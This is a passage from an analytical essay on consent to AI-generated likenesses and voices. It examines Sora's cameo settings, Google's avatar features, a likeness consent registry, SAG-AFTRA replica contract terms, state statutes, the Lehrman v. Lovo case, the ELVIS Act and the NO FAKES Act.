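None of the four settings limited what the videos could show. Within about a week of the launch, OpenAI let users write restrictions in their own words, such as a ban on putting them in political commentary. Users could also set preferences for how they appeared, such as always wearing a fedora, to use OpenAI's example. By March 2026, OpenAI offered an optional stricter mode, which its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes as limiting major changes to a person's appearance and keeping them out of embarrassing situations.

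A general rule against embarrassing videos is hard for software to apply because a video that suits a comedian might humiliate a judge. Written restrictions can cover what a particular person objects to, but only if that person anticipates it. Both protections also depend on users finding and changing the settings.

### Permission for everyone

Jake Paul, a boxer and YouTube personality, let all Sora users make videos with his cameo. Within days, they had made videos of him coming out as gay or giving make-up tutorials. He complained about them in a video of his own, but he was putting on make-up as he did so, so it is unclear how much he minded.

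That autumn, Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated content, reported that Sora users had made celebrities, including Paul and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appear to shout racist slurs. The videos imitated a real airline passenger's outburst, and the users made them with words that sounded like slurs. OpenAI said it scanned transcripts of the generated speech, but a transcript can look harmless even when the audio sounds like a slur. Copyleaks's examples don't show how common such videos were, but they do show that a permissive setting and an unreliable filter let users make people appear to say things that almost anyone would refuse to say.

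People who let everyone use their likeness for anything may not have validly consented, because valid consent must be to something definite and this permission doesn't seem to be. Permission can be valid even if the person giving it can't foresee each use, as when someone lends a car. But a car is mostly used for driving, whereas a video can show someone dancing, endorsing a candidate or confessing to a crime. The permission is more like letting strangers write letters in one's name, which a person could agree to, though few who understood the offer would.

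However, an open cameo on Sora didn't quite permit "anything", because OpenAI had content rules. At most, it permitted any video those rules allowed, which is specific enough to consent to for someone with a fair idea of the rules. On this reading, Paul's permission covered the make-up tutorials. He could dislike them and change his settings, but he couldn't complain that people had made them without permission. His permission did not cover the slurs, because he had every reason to expect OpenAI to block hate speech, and people don't agree to more just because a filter fails.

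The coming-out videos are harder to classify. Some viewers might believe them, and many people who would happily appear in a silly video would want to decide separately whether to allow a false statement about their sexuality. Paul had spent years making provocative videos for a large audience and could probably guess what strangers would do with his face. Someone who chose "everyone" because their friends had done so might not have anticipated those uses. People need to understand more to give informed consent to a broader permission, and a single tap on a menu is weak evidence of that understanding.

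A service could reduce the problem by excluding sex, politics, health and crime from the "everyone" setting unless the user allowed them separately. This would add a few questions to a process in which people already scan their face. It wouldn't have stopped the slurs, because blocking those required a better filter.

### People who never opted in

During Sora's invitation-only launch, users could generate the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, although he hadn't opted in by creating a cameo. He complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agency organisations issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for what it called "unintentional generations". OpenAI said it had strengthened its guardrails against copying people who hadn't opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

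The statement also said that OpenAI had required people to opt in from the start, so the main change was in enforcement. Because the statement gave no technical details or error rates, outsiders couldn't judge how much better the new guardrails were. Cranston thanked OpenAI for the improvement. Unlike most people who find themselves in a generated video, he had a union and an agency to press his case.

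Cranston's case was a different kind of failure from Paul's. The model had presumably learned Cranston's face from its training data, so the cameo settings had no effect. OpenAI needed a separate block on public figures who had not opted in, and that block had failed to stop videos of Cranston. Dead people such as Martin Luther King could not opt in.

A model is much less likely to have learned a private person's face than a public figure's, so the greater risk to private people comes from uploaded photographs. By March 2026, Sora users could make videos from pictures of family and friends after attesting that everyone in the picture had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to videos made with a recorded likeness, and watermarked every one that users shared.

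Limiting the content more when the proof of consent is weaker is a sensible compromise, because a false attestation does less damage if the worst available result is a video of a colleague waving. But the colleague in the photo had none of the controls that came with a cameo. They hadn't chosen who could use their face, and unless they also had a cameo, nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they would see the drafts. Sora therefore checked people who wanted to copy themselves more strictly than people who wanted to copy someone else, who only had to tick a box. Even the stricter check wasn't secure if Reality Defender was right that it had passed the face scan while impersonating celebrities.

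OpenAI shut down the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch. It scheduled the API, which let other companies' software use the model, to close on 24 September. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explains how users can export their videos and ask for refunds but gives no reason for the closure, so it doesn't show whether disputes over likenesses were the cause.

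### YouTube, Gemini and Google Vids

By late 2026, Google offered likeness features in several products, with quite different rules about who could use them.

| Feature | What the service copies | Who can make new videos with it | When the permission ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube avatar | Live recording of face and voice | The owner; others can remix published Shorts unless the owner opts out | On deletion, or after three years without new content |
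| Gemini avatar | Recording of face and voice | The owner and people the owner names | When the owner removes access, or on a date the owner sets |
| Google Vids personal avatar | Recording of face and voice | The account holder | On deletion |
| Google Vids photo avatar | One uploaded photograph, with a ready-made voice | The user who uploads it | No end date that the depicted person controls |

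YouTube's avatar, launched in April 2026, makes clips of up to eight seconds, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos* (2026). Users must be adults and own a channel. Only the owner can use an avatar for original videos. This avoids most of the difficulties with standing permission, because the person depicted writes each prompt and knows what they are agreeing to. However, friends cannot put each other in videos, which is what made cameos fun.

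Remixes, in which one user makes a new video from another's Short, are an exception. To prevent video remixes, the owner has to opt the Short out, and YouTube then also deletes any that already exist. Someone who has read that only they can use their avatar might not realise that publishing a Short can let other people rework a video containing it.

Gemini's avatar is closer to a cameo because its owner can share it with other people. Google announced sharing on 29 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Gemini Personal Avatars* (2026). The owner enters the recipient's Gmail address, and the recipient must accept before using the likeness. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* explains that the owner can see a list of recipients, set or change an expiry date for each, and remove anyone, although removal only prevents new images and videos. Only adults with personal accounts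 can create an avatar, and the feature isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Suppose a woman shares her avatar with her brother so that he can make a video for her wedding, and sets his access to expire the day after. She has chosen who can use her likeness and for how long, much more precisely than Sora's "everyone" setting would have allowed, but not what he can make with it. Google's instructions for sharing don't mention any equivalent of Sora's written restrictions, or any way for her to see what her brother makes. If he puts her in a campaign advertisement instead, he will know that he has exceeded her permission, but the software won't detect it.

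Naming the recipients is still a considerable improvement. People can judge their brother better than they can judge all the users of an app, and they can text him what the avatar is for. It's also much easier to work out who made an unwelcome video when only three people could have made it. An optional box where the owner states the avatar's purpose, shown to the recipient before they accept, would make the agreement clearer and take almost no effort to add.

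#### The photograph route in Vids

Google Vids is a video editor for presentations and office videos. Since July 2026, it has let users appear in generated clips after they complete a "secure verification process" (Google, *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026). On 17 November, Google made these recorded avatars free for personal accounts and said it restricted them to the account holder's own likeness (Google, 2026).

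On 2 November, Google had announced a second way to make an avatar. Users can upload a photograph and have the software turn it into a presenter who reads out their script. This takes a single picture, whereas a recorded avatar requires a scan of the face from several angles and a voice sample (Mehta, 2026, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*). The photo avatar speaks in one of Google's existing voices. The picture can come from the user's computer, Google Drive or Google Photos, according to HelenTech's *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に* (2026). HelenTech had the feature working on its own business account by 3 November. Administrators can switch off recorded avatars for their organisation, but not photo avatars.

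It is unclear what permission Google asks for when the photo shows someone other than the user. In Mehta's description, the user sees advice on choosing a good picture, uploads one and receives the avatar. He mentions no face scan, consent statement or attestation, though he may have left out some small print. In help pages from before users could make avatars from photos, Google said that Vids avatars "are not real people" and that its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applied to them. The first statement fit the ready-made presenters that Vids offered then, but it doesn't fit an avatar made from a photo of a colleague. The policy forbids using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, so users have to work out what the law requires. It doesn't make them state that the person in the photo has agreed.

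If no further check exists, the restriction on recorded avatars gives the colleague little protection, because a user who can't record the colleague's face can upload the colleague's profile picture instead. The result would have the wrong voice, but that would matter mainly to people who know the colleague. As with Alania-2's instant voice clones, the easier way to copy someone seems to have the weaker check.

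The rollout was also uneven. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Vids* (2026) reported unexplained delays to the photo route. McNeal's *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* (2026) reported that Google had postponed custom avatars for personal accounts a day after announcing them, also without giving a reason. Attributing either delay to concerns about consent would be a guess.

### Consent registries

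Each of these settings applies only to one company's products. A person who never wants to appear in AI videos has to rely on every company separately, including those they have never heard of. A consent registry is meant to let people state their wishes once, for all services.

RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actress Cate Blanchett co-founded, announced such a scheme, the Human Consent Standard, in May 2026. The law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) lists four things people can register: creative works, fictional characters, trademarks and similar marks, and identity, which includes a person's name, face, voice and movement. For each, they choose "allowed", "allowed with terms" or "prohibited". People must verify their identity to register, according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*. They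 can do it themselves for free or go through an agent or other representative, according to the Nelson Meers Foundation.

A developer's software is supposed to read these choices in the following way:

1. It finds a reference to the standard in a website's robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs what they may collect. Eckart Walther, another co-founder, described this step to The Verge, according to The Verge Today's *Rsl media human consent standard*.
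2. It looks up the person or work in RSL Media's registry.
3. It receives the person's choices in a machine-readable form and acts on them.

Earlier standards of this kind mostly attached terms to the content at a particular web address. The new standard attaches them to the person, wherever their likeness appears. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* quotes a description of the terms as attaching to "abstract legal entities, rather than to individual digital assets". Attaching terms to the person makes sense for faces and voices, because a user can copy someone from any one of many photographs.

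To use a registry, the developer must also know who the person is. Like a block list of names, a registry can help with a prompt that mentions Cate Blanchett, but not with an unnamed picture of a colleague. Names are also ambiguous, since two people called John Smith may have made opposite choices.

"Prohibited" is clear, because a person can refuse everything without knowing what anyone might ask. "Allowed" has the same weakness as Sora's "everyone" setting, but on a larger scale, because it applies to every AI service rather than only to the users of one app with one set of rules. "Allowed with terms" is the most promising of the three choices for people who want to license their likeness, since it can state conditions and direct the developer to someone who can answer a specific request.

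Most people will never join the registry, and a developer shouldn't treat their absence as consent, because that would turn an opt-in system into an opt-out one. A developer that already asks everyone for permission would learn little from a "prohibited" entry. The entry would mainly be useful as evidence, because a developer that had checked the registry could hardly claim later that it didn't know the person objected.

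It is much less clear who will obey the registry. Well-known actors, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition have endorsed the scheme, but they either want developers to ask permission or represent people who do. More than 1,500 publishers, brands, technology companies and media organisations reportedly support the older RSL standard for web content, but that doesn't commit them to checking a registry of faces. In June 2026, Venable still considered it an open question whether major AI developers would build the checks into their products. RSL Media said in its launch announcement, carried by AI Magazine, that AI systems "will be able to check" the registry.

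The standard is voluntary, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Venable expects responsible companies to take part for the sake of their reputations, which is plausible for large developers that want to work with Hollywood. Venable also warns that studios and distributors could refuse to work with performers who don't grant broad AI permissions. An actor might then register "allowed with terms" because a studio insisted on it, and the registry would not show that the actor had been pressured.

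## Consent clauses in performers' contracts

Studios usually ask actors to consent to a replica while offering them work. The contract can describe a definite use, which makes specific consent easier to get, but voluntary consent is harder to get because an actor who refuses may lose the job.

### The 2023 film and television terms

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios, has separate rules for two kinds of replica. A producer makes an employment-based digital replica for a particular project with the performer's participation, typically by scanning them on set. An independently created digital replica exists apart from any project. A producer might license one from an actor who had it made, and use it in a film the actor never works on. Both kinds cover voices as well as faces.

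According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a producer who wants to make an employment-based replica must give the performer 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later, and the performer must agree to the scan. The performer must also agree to the use of the replica, after receiving a "reasonably specific description" of it. The consent must be clear and conspicuous, and the performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract, so a bold paragraph above a single signature at the end isn't enough.

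The word "reasonably" worried some members. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* criticized vague language in the union's summary, particularly "reasonably", which appears there five times. SAG-AFTRA replied that an arbitrator would read it as requiring a specific description. That is probably right for a clause covering "any use in any production", but it is harder to say whether "additional scenes as the story requires" is specific enough. The union sensibly asks members to call if a description seems inadequate, but this depends on the member noticing.

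Producers don't need consent for changes that leave a performance substantially as it was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". For example, they can adjust the colour of a costume or clean up the sound. The 2023 terms also let them use a replica to dub a performance into another language without consent. Nor do they need consent to use an independently created replica in ways that the First Amendment protects, such as in satire or biographical films.

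When a producer uses an employment-based replica in the film it was made for, the pay depends on the producer's estimate of how many days the performer would have needed to play the scenes in person. Background actors receive a day's pay for a scan, and producers can't use the replicas to avoid hiring background actors or to meet the contract's minimum numbers of them. For independently created replicas, the 2023 terms required contributions to the union's benefit funds but left the fee to negotiation.

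#### An actor scanned for one film and wanted for a second

Suppose a studio hires an actor for a submarine thriller. Three days before the scan, it gives her a rider for the use of her replica in one scene without dialogue, in which a wave sweeps her down a corridor. She initials the rider. Playing the scene herself would have taken two days, and she earns $2,000 a day, so the studio owes her $4,000 for using the replica even if the effects team finishes in an afternoon.

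During editing, the director decides that the actor's character should confess to sabotage before she drowns, and wants the actor's replica to deliver the speech. The actor agreed to a wordless scene and never performed a confession, so the studio has to ask for her consent again, though it wouldn't have to ask before brightening the picture.

A year later the studio wants her replica for a sequel. The studio owns the scan and still has it on its servers, but it needs a new consent with a new description, and she can refuse or negotiate a price. If the studio sold the scan to another company, the buyer would also need her consent because, as SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* puts it, the assets "cannot be separated from the obligations that attach to them".

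If she had been in a television series, the studio could have asked for her consent to use the replica in several episodes at once, but only if it identified each episode and described how it would use the replica in it.

### What the 2025 and 2026 agreements changed

The 2023 film terms left a problem for strikes, because the union accepted that a producer could keep using a striking actor's replica to the extent that she had consented before the strike began. A studio could in principle have used the replica to finish the drowning scene while the actor was on strike.

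SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers went on strike mainly over AI. Members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement in July 2025, according to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The agreement requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike.

The film and television contract followed in 2026. The union and the studios reached a tentative deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), and members voted until 4 June. They approved it by 91.42% to 8.58%, with 19.25% of ballots returned, according to the union's *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

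Under the new contract, producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out this and the other AI terms. Unlike a right to suspend consent, the ban doesn't require actors to write to a studio and risk its displeasure. But it doesn't cover alterations that never required consent, so routine editing can continue.

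Several of the other changes close gaps in the 2023 terms:

- Producers can now make a replica from the footage they shot for the film, without a scan. The contract confirms that the rules for employment-based replicas apply to these too.
- "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene. A studio can't write the confession afterwards and claim that the replica is following the script.
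- Producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, for films and programmes that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.
- An independently created replica must earn at least the minimum rate for a day performer, and residuals (payments for later showings) wherever a live performance would have earned them.
- A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how it is used. To end that responsibility, it needs the union's approval of the buyer's finances and a written promise from the buyer to follow the contract.

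The first change makes consent to use more important than consent to a scan. An actor who receives 48 hours' notice of a scan at least knows that the studio is considering a replica, but she gets no such warning when the studio films her performance as usual.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it. An actor who doesn't ask may therefore have to decide without knowing the reason.

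Training is a much larger gap in the consent rules. A producer that is paid for licensing performances to an outside company to train a publicly available generative AI system has to notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, but it doesn't need the performers' consent. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members that it couldn't get a ban on training in that round of negotiations, partly because the courts were still considering whether training requires consent. An actor therefore has much more precise control over the use of her scan in a sequel than over the use of her films to train a model.

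### Clauses that California and New York won't enforce

California's AB 2602, which added section 927 to the state's Labor Code, protects performers with or without a union by making some replica clauses unenforceable. It applies to new replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025. New York's counterpart, section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, uses nearly the same test to determine which clauses are unenforceable.

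A clause fails only if it meets three conditions together:

1. It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a document the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose agreement expressly deals with digital replicas.

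If a clause does replace the person's work, the result depends on the other two conditions:

| | Specific description | Vague description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer or union | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Neither | Enforceable | Unenforceable |

Three of the four combinations leave the clause in force. If an unrepresented actor signs away her voice for every advertisement a named company makes over ten years, she may have a bad deal, but the statutes probably don't help her because the description is fairly specific. In California, even a vague clause can stay in force if the use fits the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of the original performance.

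Accepting a lawyer in place of a specific description is defensible, since a lawyer can explain what "all media now known or later devised" might come to mean and ask for more money. But it still allows consent to something indefinite. The union exception is stronger where the union has negotiated its own requirement for a description, as SAG-AFTRA has. But a union's agreement is a collective decision, and many members take no part in it. SAG-AFTRA reported that 78.33% of voters approved the 2023 film contract on a turnout of 38.15%, so about 30% of eligible members voted for it. By the same calculation, about 18% voted for the 2026 contract. Low turnout may just mean that members were content, but it is still a reason to ask each performer about each replica, as the film contract does.

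Striking out a clause also gives the performer only limited protection. The company can no longer rely on the clause as permission, but if it uses the replica anyway, the performer needs another law to sue under, such as the right of publicity.

### When refusing costs the job

SAG-AFTRA tells its members that, in short, a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. It adds that producers also made scanning a condition of employment before 2023, but less openly.

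On one view, the actor's consent is still voluntary. Nobody is entitled to a film role, and an actor who turns one down is no worse off than before the offer. Actors validly agree to night shoots and work in cold water on the same terms.

The comparison is weaker when the studio asks for consent late. An actor who learns about the scan on set may have turned down other work, and a crew is waiting for her answer. If she refuses, she is worse off than if she had never taken the part. The notice requirement is meant to reduce this pressure and is one of the most useful terms in the contract, although 48 hours is not long to find another job.

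A night shoot ends, but a studio can keep using a replica after the actor has gone home. If every studio demands open-ended rights, she can't avoid the demand by working for a different one. Whether her consent is voluntary then depends a good deal on what the studio asks for. If a part puts her in a flooding corridor and the studio can't film that safely, the part itself gives the studio a reason to want a replica. But if a studio demands permanent rights to her voice as a condition of hiring her for two lines in a sitcom, the demand has nothing to do with the part, and only her weak bargaining position explains why she would accept it.

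Requiring specific consent also makes that consent more voluntary. The studio can still make the job conditional on consent, but only for the use it has described, and it has to ask again for a sequel, when the actor may be in a better position to refuse. Minimum pay also helps by stopping desperate actors from undercutting each other. Neither rule gives an actor who urgently needs money much freedom to turn down the first film.

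### Clauses found after signing

In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) studied how consent works for voice actors, few of whom had support from a union or lawyer. They recruited by email 20 professionals with 4 to 20 years' experience, interviewed each for 40 to 70 minutes, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

One audiobook narrator described a contract that let the publisher replicate the narrator's voice under an attachment, Exhibit A, which the publisher signed and the narrator never saw. Agreeing to the rest of the contract can't have been informed consent to a voice clone. The California statute might not settle the matter, because a clause can be specific even if the performer never saw it. The narrator's better argument would be that a person can't agree to a document they haven't been shown.

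Another participant was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He had signed without a lawyer, and the contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other businesses. It appeared in explainer videos, commercials and a video game, and he received no additional pay. He had at least been given the wording that allowed this, but he could hardly have predicted these uses from it. If California law applied, he would have a good argument that the clause is unenforceable for new performances, because it was vague and he had no representation.

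Narrower wording didn't always help. One actor's contract for a video game included a "No-AI" clause, but the developers who synthesised the voice had never seen it. In another case, an actor had a real choice only because the agent asked a television company to confirm that it wouldn't use a recording for AI. The company refused to confirm anything, and the actor and agent turned the job down.

Some performers lost control of their audition recordings before there was any contract. Five participants are listed as having heard their auditions in released work. The 2026 film contract now restricts audition recordings to casting and requires producers to get written consent before making one public, but it doesn't bind anonymous clients on freelance websites.

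These interviews are good evidence of how consent can fail, but not of how often it does. The participants described their own experiences, and Sharma and colleagues don't report checking these accounts against the contracts. Their table of sixteen incidents lists the Exhibit A case twice and includes a scam that they label hypothetical. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, a larger follow-up by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), collected 1,067 incident reports from people in the United States, including voice actors. It covers risks from synthetic voices generally, so it doesn't give a rate for hidden clauses either.

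### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr. According to their lawsuit, the anonymous buyers were acting for Lovo, one of the cloning companies that relied on a tick box in the Consumer Reports test. The buyers told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors allege that Lovo used the recordings to make voice clones and sold access to them under invented names. Lehrman discovered his clone when he heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes.

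In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. He dismissed the claims under federal trademark law and most of the copyright claims. He rejected the claim that the clones themselves infringed copyright, because copyright doesn't cover an imitated voice. He also dismissed the claim about training as pleaded at that point. A narrower copyright claim about the use of actual recordings survived.

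Oetken also allowed the claims that most directly concerned consent to proceed. New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and he held that this can cover a digital clone. He also allowed claims under the state's consumer-protection law. The claim for breach of contract could proceed because the messages in which the buyers promised a limited use could form part of an agreement. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Lovo had deceived anyone.

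The new contract statutes would have done little for the actors, because they say they never agreed to a clause allowing clones. Having the stated purpose in writing did help them. The man who voiced the assistant had a written agreement, but it was broad enough for the company to claim that it covered everything. Asking a client what a recording is for, and keeping the reply, may help a freelancer more than a general promise to respect performers.

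### Why producers want broad clauses

Producers have practical reasons for wanting more freedom than these rules allow. They own the footage and often rewrite a film after the cast has left. A producer who needs one new line from an actor abroad might lose a week waiting for her signature, and an actor who knows the film can't open without her consent could demand an exorbitant fee. Competitors outside the union's contracts may not face this delay.

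SAG-AFTRA accepts that producers own the material but treats consent as a negotiated exception to that ownership, like the older rule that a producer must get permission and pay before reusing a clip. The contract also accommodates editing by exempting changes that keep to the original performance and by allowing consent for several episodes in advance. A producer who expects to need extra lines can describe them in the rider and agree on a price before filming, while either side can still walk away.

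The argument about competitors is a better reason not to ban replicas than to write vague clauses. The union cites companies beyond its reach as a reason it didn't seek a ban. But a studio loses very little by writing "one scene, no dialogue" instead of "any use, forever" unless it wants the other uses, and then the actor has good reason to want to know about them before she signs.

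## The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

A contract binds only the people who signed it. If a stranger clones the actor from the submarine thriller and puts her voice in a horror film, her agreement with the studio gives her no claim against the stranger. A property right would help her more, because everyone has to respect it. She could also license particular uses while keeping the right itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, treats control over one's face and voice as property of this kind. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would do the same.

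### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee has protected people's names, photographs and likenesses by statute since 1984. The old version dealt mainly with advertising, merchandise and fundraising, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to state laws. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) added voices. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. A plaintiff has to show that people can tell whose voice it is, but not that anyone copied a recording. "Every individual" has the right, so the plaintiff doesn't have to be famous, as Bette Midler had to be.

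The definition doesn't mention computers, and Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* raises the possibility that it covers human imitators, such as cover bands. If so, a Tennessee court could treat Ula Hedwig's singing in the Ford commercial as Midler's voice. In Midler's own case, the court held that under California's statute the voice was Hedwig's. The act makes exceptions for parody, news and some other uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them. But unlike the New York and Louisiana laws, it has no exemption for imitations of sound recordings, so a defendant may well argue that federal copyright law permits the imitation.

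A person can be liable under the act for:

- knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without prior consent to advertise, sell or raise funds;
- making someone's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorised it;
- supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person hasn't authorised anyone to make these available.

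Only the rule on advertising and fundraising requires a commercial purpose or an appeal for money. Right of Publicity Roadmap calls the broader coverage of the other rules a significant expansion of the 1984 law. An office worker whose voice is cloned for a prank could now have a claim if the prankster posts the recording online. She probably has no claim if he plays it to three people in the kitchen, because they are unlikely to count as "the public", or if he keeps the file to himself.

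The depicted person can sue, and so can a company that has an exclusive recording contract with them or an exclusive licence to distribute their recordings. This helps a singer whose label has more lawyers and more time to search for fakes, but it also lets the label sue when the singer would rather not. If a fan posts a song in a singer's cloned voice without asking, and the singer decides to leave it alone, the label can still sue the fan because the singer hasn't authorised the song. If she had given permission, the label would have no claim under the act, though it might have one under her contract.

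Under Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, plaintiffs can seek money and an injunction, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A violation is also a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail. The act doesn't set a minimum award, so a private person who can't prove a loss may find it hard to justify the cost of suing.

### A federal right, and the licences people could grant

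NO FAKES stands for "Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe". Its sponsors introduced the current bill, S. 4591, in May 2026, after a discussion draft in 2023 and versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's wording in June, and this section describes the committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

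The bill would give every individual the right to authorise the use of a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Either the person must not have performed in the work, or someone must have materially altered the fundamental character of their performance. A drowning scene that an actor never played would count, but a brightened version of a scene she did play would not. The definition excludes cartoons because they aren't realistic, and human impressionists because their voices aren't computer-generated. Midler might therefore have a claim over Hedwig's commercial in Tennessee but not under the federal bill.

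Making a replica would not be enough for liability. The bill's text covers those who display, distribute or transmit a replica, or otherwise make it available to the public, although Donaldson's summary describes it as covering people who produce unauthorised replicas. The committee's rewording also suggests that liability depends on use, since it changed the right the sponsors proposed in May, over the use of one's voice "in a digital replica", to a right over "the use of a digital replica". A user who clones a colleague's voice and keeps the file on a laptop would not be liable to her under the bill. The fraudsters who imitated executives on a video call might also fall outside it, because they showed their replicas to a single employee. Fraud laws would apply to them but wouldn't give the executives a claim of their own.

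#### Conditions for a licence

The right would be property, but nobody could assign it, meaning transfer it outright, while the person is alive. The committee extended this ban to involuntary transfers, so a bankrupt actor's creditors couldn't take her face. She could license it, in whole or in part and exclusively or not, on three conditions:

1. The licence can last at most ten years.
2. She has to sign it herself, in writing. The May version would have accepted the signature of an authorised representative.
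3. It must contain a "reasonably specific description" of how the licensee intends to use the replica.

If the person is under 18, a licence can last at most five years and ends when they turn 18. The child or an authorised representative can sign the agreement, and a court has to approve it.

Under the California and New York statutes, a vague clause can be valid if a lawyer negotiated it for the performer. The bill's conditions would improve on this by requiring a specific description even when the performer has a lawyer. However, none of the conditions apply to a licence under a collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas". SAG-AFTRA's film actors would therefore keep the consent rules in their own contract. But the bill doesn't specify what a union agreement must contain, and the exemption also applies to children's licences, which would otherwise need court approval.

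Under the bill, the voice actor who signed away his voice for a technology company's assistant "in perpetuity" couldn't grant a valid licence on those terms. The bill wouldn't make anyone liable for conduct under his existing contract, though, because it exempts contracts signed before it becomes law. The time limit on licences also doesn't stop the use of works already made under them, as long as the use keeps to the licence's terms. If a narrator's clone read an audiobook in the ninth year of a licence, the publisher could keep selling it after the licence expired, but would need a new licence to have the clone read another book.

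Likeness features in video generators might need redesigning. Sora's "everyone" setting is hard to call a reasonably specific description of the uses, and Gemini's sharing feature has no obvious place to enter such a description. If courts treated these settings as licences, Google would have a strong reason to add a place for it.

The effect on informal permission is less clear. Suppose a colleague agrees over lunch to appear in a birthday video and the user then posts it. There is no written licence, but the bill penalises use without "authorization", which it doesn't define. The user has some protection because a private individual is liable only if they know that the depicted person hasn't authorised the use, or deliberately avoid finding out. A user who remembers the colleague agreeing probably doesn't have that knowledge.

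### What violators would owe

Companies that don't run an online service would be liable only if they had the same knowledge required of private individuals. Platforms that host other people's uploads would generally become liable only after a valid notice or a court order, and could avoid liability by following the bill's removal procedure. The table gives the minimum awards. If the plaintiff's losses plus the violator's profits exceed the minimum, the plaintiff would get that larger sum instead.

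| Violator | For a replica | For a prohibited tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that didn't try | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

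A user who posts three videos of a colleague would owe her at least $15,000. A platform that made no effort to comply would reach the $750,000 limit after showing one of those videos 150 times. Courts could add punitive damages for malice, fraud or knowing violations. A winning plaintiff would recover reasonable lawyers' fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. As in Tennessee, a singer's record company could also sue.

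The committee added a protection for purely coincidental resemblance, under which the publisher isn't liable if the depicted person has no public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. A well-known person with a marketable voice could therefore sue over a coincidence. This comes close to the recognition test that caused trouble in the dispute over Sky, ChatGPT's synthetic voice. Scarlett Johansson could have argued that Sky was readily identifiable as her, even though OpenAI had recorded somebody else.

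Under the NO FAKES Act, Scarlett Johansson would still have had to show that OpenAI knew Sky was an unauthorised replica of her. The bill also excuses a company that isn't an online service if it withdraws the material as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. OpenAI paused Sky soon after her lawyers wrote, so it might well have owed her nothing. But the bill doesn't explain what should happen to the actress who voiced Sky and had agreed to the use of her natural voice.

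### Tools that copy one person and tools that copy anyone

It is unclear whether any court has applied Tennessee's rule on tools to an AI product, and the federal rule isn't law, so both have to be interpreted from their wording. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* reads the Tennessee rule as extending liability to generative AI services that mimic a known individual. How far that liability extends depends on the kind of service.

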